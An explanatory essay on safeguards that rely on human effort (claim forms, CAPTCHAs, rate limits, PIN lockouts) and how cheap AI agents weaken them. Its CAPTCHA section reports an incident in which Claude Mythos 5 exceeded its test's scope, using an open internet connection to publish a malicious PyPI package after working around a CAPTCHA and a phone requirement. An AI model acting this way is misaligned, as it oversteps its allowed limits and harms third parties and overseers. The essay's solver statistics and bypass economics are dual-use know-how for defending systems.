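# Safeguards that depend on human effort, and which of them fail against tireless AI agents

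## What does it mean for a safeguard to depend on human effort?

An effort-based safeguard is a protection that works mainly because each attempt to pass it requires time, attention or tedious work from a person. For example, an airline may owe a passenger $200 for a delayed flight, but the passenger has to find the compensation form, dig out the booking reference, explain what happened and write again if the airline first refuses. No rule stops passengers with weak cases from claiming, but many don't, because an evening is worth more to them than a small chance of $200. The airline can staff its claims desk on the assumption that these passengers won't claim.

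Many other protections also depend at least partly on human effort: CAPTCHAs (puzzles that websites use to tell people from programs), limits on password attempts, the paperwork for public benefits, checks against fraud, AI models' refusals of harmful requests, and government procedures for collecting public comments. *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems*, by mySociety, a British charity that builds civic websites, adds planning objections, letters to elected representatives and freedom-of-information requests. The charity says friction limits how much all of these are used, because people who might take part find the process slow or think it needs expertise.

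An AI agent is a system built on a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, that can use tools such as a web browser and carry out many steps with little supervision. Agents change how much human effort a task takes, because an agent can fill in the airline's form and do so again after a refusal.

### When an attempt is worth making

Three quantities describe the passenger's choice. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt succeeds, *V* the value of success, and *c* the cost per attempt, meaning what one try costs the person or organisation behind it in money, labour and risk. A person tries when

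p × V > c

Suppose bad weather probably caused the delay, so the $200 claim has only a 10% chance of succeeding and is worth $20 on average. If claiming takes two hours and the passenger values an hour at $30, the attempt costs $60 of time and is not worth making. If an agent can do the same work for 50 cents of computing, the claim becomes worth making.

When an attempt costs $60, a $200 claim is worth filing only if its chance of success is above 30%, but when an attempt costs 50 cents, the threshold falls to 0.25%. The airline should therefore expect more claims from other passengers too, and weaker ones on average. Some of the new claims, though, will be ones with a 20% or 25% chance of success that deserved a review but were not previously worth filing.

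Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, use the same rule to predict that requests to government will rise as agents make them easier. They concede that individuals rarely follow the rule exactly, since stigma and psychological frictions also affect their decisions, but argue that it often describes a whole population well. Some evidence from before language models supports the prediction. When Boston introduced an app that simply made it easier to request city services, reports rose by 33%. Agents may also raise the other side of the inequality. A more convincing submission has a higher *p*, and an agent that gathers every relevant document may raise *V* too, much as an accountant finds a client a larger refund.

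An attempt can be expensive even when labour is cheap, because *c* includes risk. Suppose the airline caught one in 20 false claims and fined the claimant $500 each time. A false claim that took 50 cents of computing would then cost $25.50 on average, more than the $20 it stood to bring in.

### When trying again costs almost nothing

The passenger made a single claim, but many safeguards allow a second try and a third. If each try succeeds with chance *p*, it fails with chance 1 − p. When the tries are independent of one another, all *N* of them fail with chance (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

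1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose each try at a check has a 1% chance of passing, and a try takes a person ten minutes or costs an agent five cents.

| Number of tries | Chance of at least one success | Person's time | Agent's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10 minutes | $0.05 |
| 10 | 10% | 1 hour 40 minutes | $0.50 |
| 100 | 63% | 16 hours 40 minutes | $5 |
| 300 | 95% | 50 hours | $15 |

Few people would spend fifty hours, more than a working week, on a task that fails 99 times in 100 unless the prize were large, but a cost of fifteen dollars would deter hardly anyone.

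If *p*, *V* and *c* don't change after a failed attempt, anyone who had good reason to try once has the same reason to try again. They stay roughly constant for an agent, but for a person *c* rises with boredom and discouragement, and people give up on things they would have been right to continue. Much of the protection that effort provided came from this rise in *c*. A check that sometimes failed on the first try could still be good enough, because hardly anyone tried a hundred times.

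The formula overstates the danger when tries are not independent. If the airline rejects a claim because the claimant was never on the flight, rewording it 300 times won't help. Targets also differ in how likely each try is to succeed, so an average chance of 1% can include some targets where a try soon succeeds and others where none ever will.

In one test, an AI model found, for a small sum, a software flaw that human reviewers had missed for 27 years. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe the test in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. The AI company Anthropic set the model, which it initially gave only to selected partners, looking for flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. After a thousand runs the model had found several dozen, including the 27-year-old bug, which would let an attacker crash machines remotely. The run that found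 this bug cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. The fairer price for the discovery is therefore the cost of all thousand runs, which was under $20,000.

Agents can show the same persistence inside a live system. After the 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, investigators reconstructed around 17,600 agent actions over four and a half days. In *I keep thinking about these 17,600 attempts*, Lorica (2026) observes that most of the attempts achieved nothing and that this hardly mattered.

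### Three jobs that effort does

Effort limits volume, deters repeated attempts, and signals sincerity or ability. A single safeguard may rely on effort for all three, which makes it easy to miss which of them it has lost when the effort disappears.

The effort of making a submission often limits volume even when no rule does. A council may receive forty objections to a housing scheme because only forty residents found the notice, read the plans and wrote in. Institutions then plan their capacity around that low volume. Schmitz and colleagues note that many public services run close to capacity, and that some governments knowingly tolerate, or even deliberately maintain, the burdens that hold demand down.

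The effect of a growing number of submissions depends on how much work it takes the institution to read, check or answer each one. A letter that took a resident two hours to write might take an official twenty minutes to handle, so the sender used to spend more time than the reader. If an agent drafts the letter for a few cents, the official still needs the twenty minutes, and perhaps longer, because machine-written submissions can run to many pages. Schmitz and colleagues separate growth in the number of requests from growth in the complexity of each one, because a limit on how many requests a person may send does little about requests that have become harder to answer. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an upper-bound estimate by the research group Epoch AI that nearly 2 billion agents could soon exist if they run on cheap models.

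Deterring repetition matters most where one success is enough, as with guessing a password, or where every attempt burdens somebody even when it fails. Vexatious litigants burden courts in the second way by filing one meritless claim after another, each of which they have a right to file. According to Schmitz and colleagues, the cost of filing has so far kept such litigants rare enough for courts to deal with them ad hoc, but AI agents could make them much more common. Some institutions may have no written rule against persistence because they have never needed one.

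Effort also carries information. A council that receives a hundred handwritten letters about a new bypass can infer that the writers care about it, because residents who barely care do not write. Economists call such an action a costly signal. It is informative because it is easier for able or sincere people than for others. Job applications and cover letters work partly in this way, and so do ordeals, which are deliberately tiresome requirements meant to deter people who do not need a benefit much. mySociety warns that where institutions treat volume as a proxy for strength of feeling, growing AI use will make volume a less reliable signal.

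Letters can lose their value as a signal even if a council receives no more of them than last year. Once councillors know that any letter may have taken ten seconds to write, a letter that took two hours counts for less too. This loss is harder to notice than a backlog. Claims staff who fall three months behind know that something has changed, but councillors may never find out that they have misjudged local opinion.

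### How far the cost of an attempt has fallen

The best measure of the change in *c* is the price of getting an AI model to perform at a fixed level. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) calculated this price for Epoch AI on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. The price of a given score has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year.

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report that in January 2025 OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science at an average cost of 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, scored as well for 0.04 cents a question. The price of a given level of performance falls fastest when that level is new, by about 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later.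 Paperwork and claim forms call for abilities that models have had for some time, so the price of completing them with AI has probably already been through its steepest fall.

Estimates of the rate vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work that found prices falling 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance, and other work that found 24.5-fold on one mathematics test and 3.23-fold on another. Here, the disagreement mostly affects how soon the price becomes low. An agent's task that costs $60 today, as much as the passenger's two hours, would cost 50 cents in less than two years at 13-fold a year, and in about four years at 3.23-fold. Both projections assume that the trend continues, which Roodman and Bye leave as an open question.

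Answering a benchmark question doesn't cost the same as making an attempt, though, and Roodman and Bye themselves call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market. Nils Lehr, a reader, objected beneath their article that AI companies are making large losses, so part of the fall in price may be a subsidy from investors. A bigger difference is that an attempt can also need an account, a supporting document or a person to press the button, and none of these gets 13 times cheaper every year.

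The evidence so far suggests that people still do much of the work themselves. Schmitz and colleagues collected 84 cases in which officials or reputable third parties had attributed a surge in demand for government services to AI. In almost all of them, a language model had written the text and a person had done everything else by hand. They saw no evidence yet of more sophisticated use, such as agents navigating government websites on their own.

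Partial automation can be enough, however. Suppose writing takes 90 of the passenger's 120 minutes. If a chatbot does the writing, the remaining half-hour costs $15, so the $20 claim is now worth filing. This is true even though no agent has used the airline's website and *c* has fallen only to a quarter of its original value.

### Friction and hard barriers

A hard limit is a protection that does not weaken with more attempts, such as a cap tied to something scarce or a requirement the applicant cannot meet by trying again. In the formula, it either fixes *N* at a small number or makes *p* zero. With three tries at 1% each, an attacker gets through about 3% of the time, whether a try costs $60 or nothing. But the cap must be tied to something the attacker cannot get more of. Someone who can open 100 accounts, with three tries on each, has 300 tries and again a 95% chance of getting through.

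Computer security has for decades used the term "work factor" for protection that depends on effort. The idea is that a stronger measure makes more work for the attacker. Saltzer and Schroeder discussed it in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a founding text of the field. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* recounts that they took the idea from physical security and thought it applied only imperfectly to computers.

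Modern operating systems have layers of defences, so an attacker who finds one flaw still faces other obstacles. Carlini and colleagues write that some of these layers make an attack "tedious, rather than impossible", and that language models working at large scale get through tedious steps quickly. They expect defences that rely mainly on friction to become considerably weaker against attackers who use such models. They think defences that impose hard barriers remain important, and name two: KASLR, which places the core of the operating system at a random location in memory, and W^X, which keeps any region of memory from being both writable and executable.

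Some of their own results support the distinction. In one attack on FreeBSD, another operating system, the model had a sequence of instructions more than 1,000 bytes long and room for only 200. It split the sequence across six messages to the server and took full control of the machine. Such a shortage of space may take a human expert an afternoon to work around, but it doesn't make the attack impossible. In Linux, the model found several flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but even after several thousand scans it had not turned any of them into a working exploit, which the authors attribute to the system's layered defences.

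Other results in the same post make this distinction less clear. Starting from an ordinary user's account on a Linux machine, the model did gain complete control in nearly a dozen cases by chaining together two, three or sometimes four flaws. In one case, it used the first flaw only to get around KASLR, by finding out where things were in memory. KASLR is therefore a hard barrier only if the attacker lacks a second flaw that reveals this. Repeating the same blind attack will not beat it, but searches that take little human effort are very good at finding second flaws, so barriers of this type can still fail against a model that keeps looking for different ways around them.

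The same is true outside computing. An airline that checks every claim against its passenger list has a hard barrier against people who never flew, provided that nobody else can access the list and that the clerk actually checks it.

### Four questions to put to any safeguard

1. *Does protection come from the cost per attempt?* One way to find out is to imagine that an attempt is free and that whoever makes it never gets bored. A form that merely takes an hour to complete then protects nothing. A match against the passenger list works as well as it did before.

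2. *Does a failed attempt have consequences?* If the worst outcome is a polite refusal, failure costs only labour, and labour is what agents make cheap. A fine, a lost deposit or a closed account adds something to *c* that falling computing prices do not touch.

3. *Does something scarce cap the number of attempts?* One claim per ticket is a real cap, since each ticket costs money. One claim per email address is not, since anyone can have as many addresses as they like.

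4. *Who pays for checking?* Cheap attempts push costs onto the receiver, and the receiver's countermeasures can push them on again. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), a study of AI in scholarly publishing, concludes that defences rarely remove a risk without moving it somewhere else, and that anyone judging a defence should count the human work of verifying its results, the errors it introduces and the people who bear those errors. Sophisticated users may adapt to a new control while ordinary ones go on paying for it. If the airline responds to a wave of machine-written claims by demanding a notarised statement, the agents' owners may find a cheap notary, and the passenger who really did spend the night at the airport has one more errand to run.

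## Can CAPTCHAs still keep automated visitors out?

CAPTCHA stands for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". In a Turing test, a human judge tries to work out whether they are talking to a machine. A computer does the judging in a CAPTCHA, so a website can test every visitor without hiring anyone. Websites put CAPTCHAs in front of actions that can do harm when repeated in bulk, such as opening accounts, posting comments or trying out stolen passwords.

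Von Ahn, Blum, Hopper and Langford set out the idea in a 2003 paper, *CAPTCHA: Using Hard AI Problems for Security*. As the title suggests, the test was meant to use a problem that people could solve and computers could not. A CAPTCHA that worked perfectly would stop programs however often they tried.

### How CAPTCHAs came to have a price

A correct answer to a CAPTCHA shows that a person solved it, but not that the person is the visitor. Spammers can pay other people to solve CAPTCHAs, and by 2010 this was an established business. Krebs on Security (2010), a news site about online crime, reported that the service Captchabot sold about 1,000 solved CAPTCHAs for $1. The people solving them, in China, India and Eastern Europe, earned pennies an hour. The service claimed a success rate of at least 80%, and customers paid only for correct answers.

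Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues (2010), in *Re: CAPTCHAs*, studied this market and proposed judging CAPTCHAs purely by comparing the price of a solution with the value of what the CAPTCHA protects. At Captchabot's price, a solution costs a tenth of a cent, so a CAPTCHA deters only spammers who expect to make less than that from each fake account. The workers could solve almost any CAPTCHA. Anderson (2010) recounts that the researchers even received two correct solutions to CAPTCHAs in Klingon, a language invented for *Star Trek*.

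Motoyama and colleagues concluded that a CAPTCHA is an economic obstacle rather than a technological one, but still useful. In a passage quoted in *Economics of CAPTCHA* (2010), they argue that the added friction makes attacks less profitable, so a website can rely less on defences that cost more and bother its users more.

Prices are still of the same order. *Broken Gates* (Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues, 2026) compared seven commercial solving services, which use human workers, software or both, and found prices between $0.10 and $5.00 per 1,000 CAPTCHAs. Even without AI, people working for very low wages had made CAPTCHAs cheap to pass by 2010.

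### From distorted letters to invisible scores

The earliest CAPTCHAs showed distorted letters for the visitor to type. Neural networks learned to read these, with success rates above 94% in studies that Ousat and colleagues cite. Many websites switched to pictures. In an image grid, such as the one in Google's reCAPTCHA v2, the visitor picks every square that contains, say, a bus. Interactive puzzles require more than recognition, such as sliding a jigsaw piece into its gap, turning a picture upright, clicking icons in a given order or adding up the dots on several dice.

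The newest type of CAPTCHA has no puzzle. Google's reCAPTCHA v3 gives each visit a score between 0 and 1, based on the visitor's behaviour and browser. By default, a score above 0.5 counts as acceptable, though each website chooses what to do with the score. Turnstile, from the internet company Cloudflare, also checks the browser in the background. According to United Nations University, it makes the browser do small calculations that the visitor never sees, so the visitor's computer does the work instead of the visitor.

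Estimates differ on which type of CAPTCHA is most common. Ousat and colleagues crawled the landing pages of 350,174 popular websites and found one of the four main bot defences on 35,786 of them. In 67% of these cases, it was reCAPTCHA v3. They treat the total as a minimum because CAPTCHAs usually appear on sign-up and login pages rather than landing pages. *Robot Visions* (2026) cites earlier research that found CAPTCHAs on over a quarter of the top million websites, 94% of which used visual challenges.

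### How well AI solves the puzzles

Programs could get through many image grids before AI agents existed. In 2016, a program built by Sivakorn and colleagues solved 71% of reCAPTCHA's image challenges. In 2024, Plesner and colleagues trained an image-recognition model on 14,000 reCAPTCHA pictures, and it solved one kind of grid almost perfectly. Salman and Bicakci (2026) review this history in *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era* and point out a weakness of such specialised solvers. The 2024 model could recognise only 13 kinds of object, so a website could defeat it by asking for boats, taxis or tractors.

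Vision-language models, which take in pictures and written instructions together, don't need separate training for each type of puzzle. In 2025, Teoh and colleagues built a solver called Halligan on one such model, OpenAI's GPT-4o. It solved 60.7% of challenges across 26 families of CAPTCHA and 68% on reCAPTCHA v2, with a median time of 22 seconds. Halligan was much more general than earlier solvers, but at about $24 per 1,000 challenges, it cost several times more than any of the services that Ousat and colleagues compared.

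Salman and Bicakci's own solver, from September 2026, is both general and cheap. A fast, specialised detector handles familiar pictures, and a slower vision-language model takes over when the detector's confidence is low. The detector trains on each of the slower model's answers and typically learns a new kind of object after one or two puzzles. The combined system labelled 85.4% of test pictures correctly, and it runs on its owner's computer with no fee per puzzle.

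The two researchers then acted as the website and altered the pictures to fool the detector. Its accuracy fell from 83% to 0%. The slower model still recognised most of the altered pictures, and retraining the detector on that model's answers raised its accuracy to 65%. In a simulated year in which the website made new alterations every month, the detector recovered each time. A real website could do things that the simulation left out, and labelling single pictures is easier than passing a whole grid, where one missed square can mean failure. But a website that changes its puzzles can no longer assume that bots will keep failing until a programmer updates them.

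General-purpose models' success rates vary much more from puzzle to puzzle. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight of these models on ten types of CAPTCHA, which they had to solve by looking at a web page and clicking, dragging or typing. The table gives success rates for five of them on uncluttered pages.

| Model | Typing distorted text | Sliding a piece into place | Clicking icons in order | Restoring scrambled tiles | Average, all ten types |
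|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 98% | 56% | 97% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 92% | 28% | 54% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 69% | 25% | 37% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 48% | 22% | 0% | 35% |
| Qwen-Max | 56% | 4% | 0% | 0% | 9% |

All the leading models can now get past distorted text, but even the best one had trouble clicking icons in order. Scores fell when the researchers surrounded the puzzle with distracting web content, and fell further when a correct answer also had to come with a plausible record of clicks and drags. Some of these models' makers have since released stronger ones, so the scores are better evidence of which puzzles are harder than of what the best AI can do now.

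Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *COGNITION*, found a similar pattern in seven earlier models. The models did well when they only had to recognise something, and badly when they had to click an exact spot, count objects in a cluttered picture or track several objects and their positions. Often a model described the right target but gave the wrong coordinates for it. Based on these findings, Wang and colleagues added precise clicking and counting to a puzzle about choosing an animal, and the best models' success rate dropped from over 95% to 0%.

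A redesign of this kind may stop working soon after somebody trains a model on the new puzzle. In *CaptchaArena*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) generated 50,000 puzzles of 20 types, including precise clicking, ordering and counting dice, and trained a small model on some of them. Training raised its success rate from 11.4% to 71.7%, compared with 94.1% for people. The low starting score is misleading because, before training, the model pressed the submit button on only about a fifth of the puzzles, so many of its failures came from not finishing rather than from not working out the answer.

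Puzzles designed to stop language models can also be vulnerable to much simpler programs. Help Net Security's *An AI CAPTCHA solver talked itself out of the right answer* describes a puzzle in which the visitor rotates part of a photograph until it lines up with the rest. Gemini 3.1 Pro took 67 seconds and got seven out of ten right. Two other AI models got one each, about what they would get by guessing among the eight possible answers. A script based on mathematics from the 1970s solved all ten in 0.006 seconds each.

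### The model that got stuck on a puzzle

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. In one, Claude Mythos 5 was told to break into a fictional company and that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The model decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed, and needed an account to do so.

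*AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too* (Capelouto, 2026) reports that a CAPTCHA in the sign-up process stumped the model, whose transcript runs to 1,022 pages. *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a more detailed account, in which the model had to pick the shape that didn't match the others. It kept going over the same images and doubting its conclusions until the challenge expired. Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, also cites unofficial reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed all 48 levels of a game made of CAPTCHA-like puzzles, and comments, "It's hard to know what to believe right now."

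Both reports could easily be true. In Song and colleagues' test, the same model could score 100% on one puzzle and 56% on another, and an agent that sees the answer can still run out of time. The Mythos episode is also a single run, and the model eventually got its account. According to Anthropic's timeline, it tried many email providers, then searched for a phone number it could use to register an email address, and even for money to buy one. It never got the number, but it found a free, disposable email provider that PyPI had not blocked, registered, and published its package. PyPI removed the package within an hour of publication, but fifteen outside systems had already installed it.

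The puzzle therefore slowed the model down, but it had plenty of time. The runs in the four incidents lasted between roughly 10 and 34 hours of active work. A person might well have given up after a morning of trying to solve the puzzle. Requiring a phone number was a better barrier because the model could not get one by trying again, but only some of the ways to get an email address required one.

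### Why a 60% pass rate is enough

A CAPTCHA solver that succeeds 60% of the time is more than adequate for most attackers, because a failed attempt usually leads to another puzzle. If attempts are independent, the solver gets through within three tries about 94% of the time.

A spammer who wants 10,000 accounts would need about 16,500 attempts at Halligan's 60.7% success rate. At 2.4 cents per attempt, that costs just under $400. A service that charges $2 per 1,000 solutions would do the same job for $20. The CAPTCHA therefore adds between a fifth of a cent and four cents to the price of each account, and Halligan's failure rate of nearly 40% makes very little difference.

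A website cannot lock out everyone who fails a CAPTCHA once, because people fail too. At the 94.1% success rate in Zhang and colleagues' study, that rule would turn away about one person in 17. A second attempt would let in most of those people, but it would also let an automated solver with a 60% success rate pass 84% of the time.

Retries help less when a solver keeps failing on the same puzzles. Before its last stage of training, Zhang and colleagues' model solved 70.5% of puzzles on the first try and 86.0% within five. If the five tries had been independent, it would have solved 99.8%. Its failures were concentrated in a few puzzle types, and four of them accounted for three-fifths of the gap between its performance and people's. A website that used only those types would get more protection than the average suggests, at least until someone trained a solver on them. But if the website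 drew a new puzzle at random from all 20 types for each try, a bot could keep failing hard puzzles until it got an easy one.

### When there is no puzzle to solve

Invisible scoring removes the puzzle that a spammer could send to a worker. Ousat and colleagues tested CAPTCHA-solving services on websites they had set up themselves. Each service made 100 attempts at every defence it claimed to support. All seven passed reCAPTCHA v2 every time, as did the six that offered Turnstile on that defence. On reCAPTCHA v3, the average success rate was 23%. Three of the services never reached the required score, and the best reached it 63% of the time. This is probably because v3 scores the visit itself, and an answer produced on somebody else's computer has none of the visit's history.

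An AI agent can operate the browser itself, so it avoids this problem, but most of the off-the-shelf agents in the study also failed. Only one consistently passed reCAPTCHA v3. It ran as an extension in an ordinary Chrome browser signed in to a Google account. To find out why it passed, the researchers tested four other agents in several browser set-ups, with 20 trials of each combination. Every visit without an established account scored 0.1, even with a newly created Google account. With an established account and its browsing history, all four agents succeeded in 18 to 20 of the 20 trials, and the remaining failures came from agents that didn't finish the form.

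The researchers then swapped the language models behind two of the agents. Some models completed the login much less often than others, but every completed login scored at least 0.9. In this experiment, reCAPTCHA v3 was mostly measuring whether the account had prior activity, and hardly measuring whether a person was at the keyboard. It probably couldn't distinguish a passenger from an agent filing an airline claim in that passenger's own browser.

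The need for an established account is a real obstacle for someone who wants to send thousands of fake claims, but it is a one-time cost because the attacker can reuse the account. If an account cost $20 and lasted for 1,000 attempts, it would add two cents to each. Ousat and colleagues found that v3 added no measurable cost per attempt, but they already had a suitable account, so their finding leaves out the price of acquiring one. It also comes from their own test sites and from desktop Chrome, and a busy commercial site might notice one account logging in hundreds of times. They recommend tying trust to a particular device, so that the trust cannot move with the account.

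*Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents*, published by the bot-detection company Roundtable, compared five invisible systems on 150 automated visits each, split equally among simple scripts, browser automation tools and AI agents. Detection rates ranged from 33% to 87%. Turnstile and FingerprintJS Pro, which rely mainly on device and network characteristics, had the lowest rates. reCAPTCHA v3 and hCaptcha, which also look at behaviour, did better, though ChatGPT's agent got past reCAPTCHA v3 while filling in a sign-up form.

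Roundtable's own system came first, and the company's two founders wrote the report. They acknowledge that they didn't measure how often each system mistakes a person for a bot. Without that number, a high detection rate means little, since a system that blocked everybody would score 100%. The poor result for systems that mainly check the device is more credible, because it fits what Ousat and colleagues, who had no product to sell, found when they tested Turnstile.

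### What CAPTCHAs still do, and what they cost people

Even a tenth of a cent per CAPTCHA matters to an attacker who depends on enormous volume. Ousat and colleagues cite the internet company Akamai, which counted 193 billion attempts in 2024 to log in with stolen passwords. If each attempt had required a solved CAPTCHA at $1 per 1,000, the attackers would have paid $193 million. Most stolen passwords no longer work, so for many of these attempts even a tiny cost would exceed the expected gain. hCaptcha (2026), which sells CAPTCHAs, similarly argues that they reduce the number of attacks by making them slower and more expensive.

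CAPTCHAs also stop crude scripts that lack a solver, and some attackers will move to an easier website. A puzzle can serve as a second check. The invisible version of reCAPTCHA v2 shows a grid only when its background check is inconclusive, so many visitors never see one. Passing the grid adds a little evidence that the visitor is human, but Ousat and colleagues advise websites to treat it as weak because anyone can buy a solution.

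Roundtable found that many agents refused to solve CAPTCHAs. In Ousat and colleagues' test, Perplexity's Comet browser declined to fill in the login forms, citing concerns about getting around authentication. In these cases the protection comes from the AI company's policy, and an attacker can choose a different agent.

CAPTCHAs have burdened people from the start. *How Good Are Humans at Solving CAPTCHAs?* (2010) found that the puzzles were often difficult for humans. Audio versions, which people who cannot see the picture depend on, were the hardest, and non-native English speakers were slower and less accurate on puzzles designed around English. Websites can also lose sign-ups. In an example from United Nations University, the share of visitors who completed registration rose from 48% to 64% after a CAPTCHA was removed.

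Invisible scoring saves people this work but may disadvantage some visitors. A system that relies on account history has less information about a visitor who has no Google account or regularly clears their cookies. Ousat and colleagues tested only agents, so their results don't show how reCAPTCHA v3 scores a person in a private browsing window.

Even a quick puzzle costs an honest visitor more than it costs a spammer. If it takes ten seconds and the visitor values their time at $30 an hour, solving it costs them about eight cents, or about eighty times what the solving service Captchabot charged per puzzle in 2010.

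## When does a limit on attempts hold?

A website that cannot reliably tell people from programs can still count attempts and refuse any beyond a set number. A rate limit allows a certain number of attempts per minute or per day, a lockout stops further attempts after a run of failures, and a quota sets a total for a longer period, such as a year. Each has to count attempts against something, and the easier it is to get more of that thing, the weaker the limit.

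| What the limit counts | How someone can get more of it | Honest people it may block |
|---|---|---|
| Internet address | Rent addresses from a proxy service, which relays traffic through other connections | Students, office workers and mobile users who share an address |
| Account | Sign up again, or attack many existing accounts | Owners whose accounts a stranger has locked by guessing wrongly |
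| Payment card | Get prepaid or virtual cards, or buy stolen card numbers | People without a card, and families who share one |
| Person | Apply in the name of a colleague or relative | People with many legitimate applications |

Internet addresses are usually the easiest of these to replace, though Japan has used them to block public comments. If a website allows five attempts per address, a spammer who rents 1,000 addresses gets 5,000 attempts.

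### Three guesses at a PIN

A four-digit PIN has 10,000 possible values. If PINs are random and an account locks after three wrong guesses, a thief has a 0.03% chance of opening any one account. But the lock doesn't limit how many accounts a thief can try, so a thief who makes three guesses at each of a million accounts can expect to open about 300.

The effort of guessing used to supply some of the missing protection. At ten seconds a guess, three million guesses would take a person about four years of full-time work. Simple scripts removed the need for that work on ordinary login pages long before AI agents existed. Agents could also remove it where each guess means working through a phone menu or an unfamiliar form.

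PINs that people choose are much easier to guess than random ones. *A birthday present every eleven wallets?* (Bonneau, Preibusch and Anderson, 2012) begins with 1.8 million four-digit sequences from leaked passwords and about 200,000 iPhone unlock codes, because no set of real banking PINs was available. The three most common choices covered 8% of the first set and 9% of the second. With PINs like these, three guesses at each of a million accounts would open more than 80,000. FlowingData's *using the same four digit pin as others* (2025) describes a newer ABC News analysis of leaked data, in which five guesses succeeded one time in eight.

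People choose banking PINs more carefully. Bonneau and colleagues surveyed over 1,100 bank customers and combined the answers with their model of how people pick numbers. According to Light Blue Touchpaper's *How hard are PINs to guess?*, a blog post about the study, a thief with six guesses had less than a 2% chance of finding the PIN. The thief got six guesses because cash machines and card readers kept separate counts, each with a limit of three. If the thief knew the owner's date of birth, the chance rose to about 9%, and over 99% of customers carried their date of birth in the same wallet as their cards.

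Banks can refuse the 100 most common PINs, which cuts a thief's success rate to about 0.2% if the thief doesn't know the customer's birthday. But a general list can't exclude each customer's birthday. Bonneau and colleagues estimated that a competent thief could use a card from one in 11 stolen wallets at banks that allowed weak PINs, and still from one in 18 at banks that prohibited them.

A short PIN is still workable on a bank card because the thief needs the card too. Making three guesses at each of a million cards would require stealing a million cards. On a website that asks only for an account number and a PIN, nothing comparable limits how many accounts an attacker can target.

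The US standards agency NIST sets login rules for federal online services. Its *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* requires services to disable a login method on an account after no more than 100 consecutive failures. A hundred guesses at a random six-digit code have a 0.01% chance of success. For a PIN that unlocks a login key on the user's own device, the limit is ten.

NIST also requires services to reject common passwords. The list of rejected passwords should be long enough that an attacker reaches the attempt limit before guessing one that customers are likely to have. This deals with predictable passwords, but the limit still applies to each account separately. An attacker who could make 100 guesses at a six-digit code on each of a million accounts would expect to get into about 100 of them.

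### When accounts are free

Unlike the PIN thief, who attacks other people's accounts, someone who wants extra votes, free trials or compensation payments can create new accounts. In a 2002 paper, the computer scientist John Douceur called this a Sybil attack, in which an attacker gets around a per-person rule by creating or controlling many identities. He argued that, in practice, a system can rule this out only if a central authority vouches for each participant's identity. Making every newcomer do a difficult computation doesn't solve the problem, because someone with a hundred times the computing power of an ordinary participant can pass as a hundred participants.

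Free accounts turn a limit back into an effort barrier. If an account costs *a* to open and allows *k* attempts, and each attempt costs *c*, the full cost per attempt is

c + a/k

Suppose a website allows three tries per account. If a person takes six minutes to sign up and their time costs $30 an hour, each account costs $3, which adds $1 to each try. If an agent can open an account for six cents, that adds two cents to each try. An agent that needs 300 tries at five cents each can then open 100 accounts and pay $21 in total, compared with $15 without the limit.

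A website can raise *a* by requiring something that costs more to obtain, such as a phone number. It can also reduce *k*, but cutting it from three tries to one adds only four cents to the agent's cost per try, and honest users can no longer correct a typing mistake. AI companies that limit repeated requests to their models have the same problem if a user can open another account. To make the limit hard again, the website has to make identities scarce, for example by requiring proof that each account belongs to a different person.

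### Slowing an agent and stopping it

A limit can delay further attempts or stop them altogether, and NIST's rule for fingerprint and face recognition does both. After five consecutive failures, the system must wait at least 30 seconds before allowing each further attempt, and after 50 it must turn off biometric login. Systems that can detect fakes, such as a photograph held up to the camera, may allow ten failures before the delay and 100 in total.

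A delay between attempts does little by itself to stop a patient attacker. With 30 seconds between guesses, trying all 10,000 four-digit PINs takes three and a half days. Hardly anyone would keep guessing that long, but the agents in the Hugging Face intrusion kept working for four and a half days. To stop an agent, the delay has to outlast its owner's interest in what the PIN protects, and waiting takes the owner almost no effort.

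Delays work much better when the secret being guessed expires. Under NIST's rules, a login code sent to a phone is valid for at most ten minutes. A 30-second delay between guesses would leave time for about 20 guesses at a six-digit code, which together have a 0.002% chance of success. An attacker could ask for a new code, but NIST requires the count of failures to carry over. Delays can also grow. If the first is 30 seconds and the delay doubles each time, the first twenty add up to about a year.

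Even a limit that ends attempts can fail against a patient attacker, depending on what resets the count. NIST's limit of 100 applies to *consecutive* failures, and NIST recommends disregarding earlier failures once the owner logs in successfully. Suppose an owner logs in every day, and an attacker who already has the password makes 50 guesses a day at the six-digit code. The count never reaches 100, and after a year the attacker has made 18,250 guesses and had a 1.8% chance of getting in. An attacker who did this to 1,000 such accounts would get into about 18 of them, unless the service noticed the failures in some other way.

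Under a permanent lockout, an owner who forgets a PIN may lose the use of a device. In a comment on a draft of the rules, SEWG asked NIST to replace the lockout after ten wrong PINs with a waiting time that would allow, for instance, 100 attempts a year. This would raise a thief's chance of guessing a random four-digit PIN from 0.1% in total to 1% every year. NIST kept the limit of ten.

### Six grant applications a year

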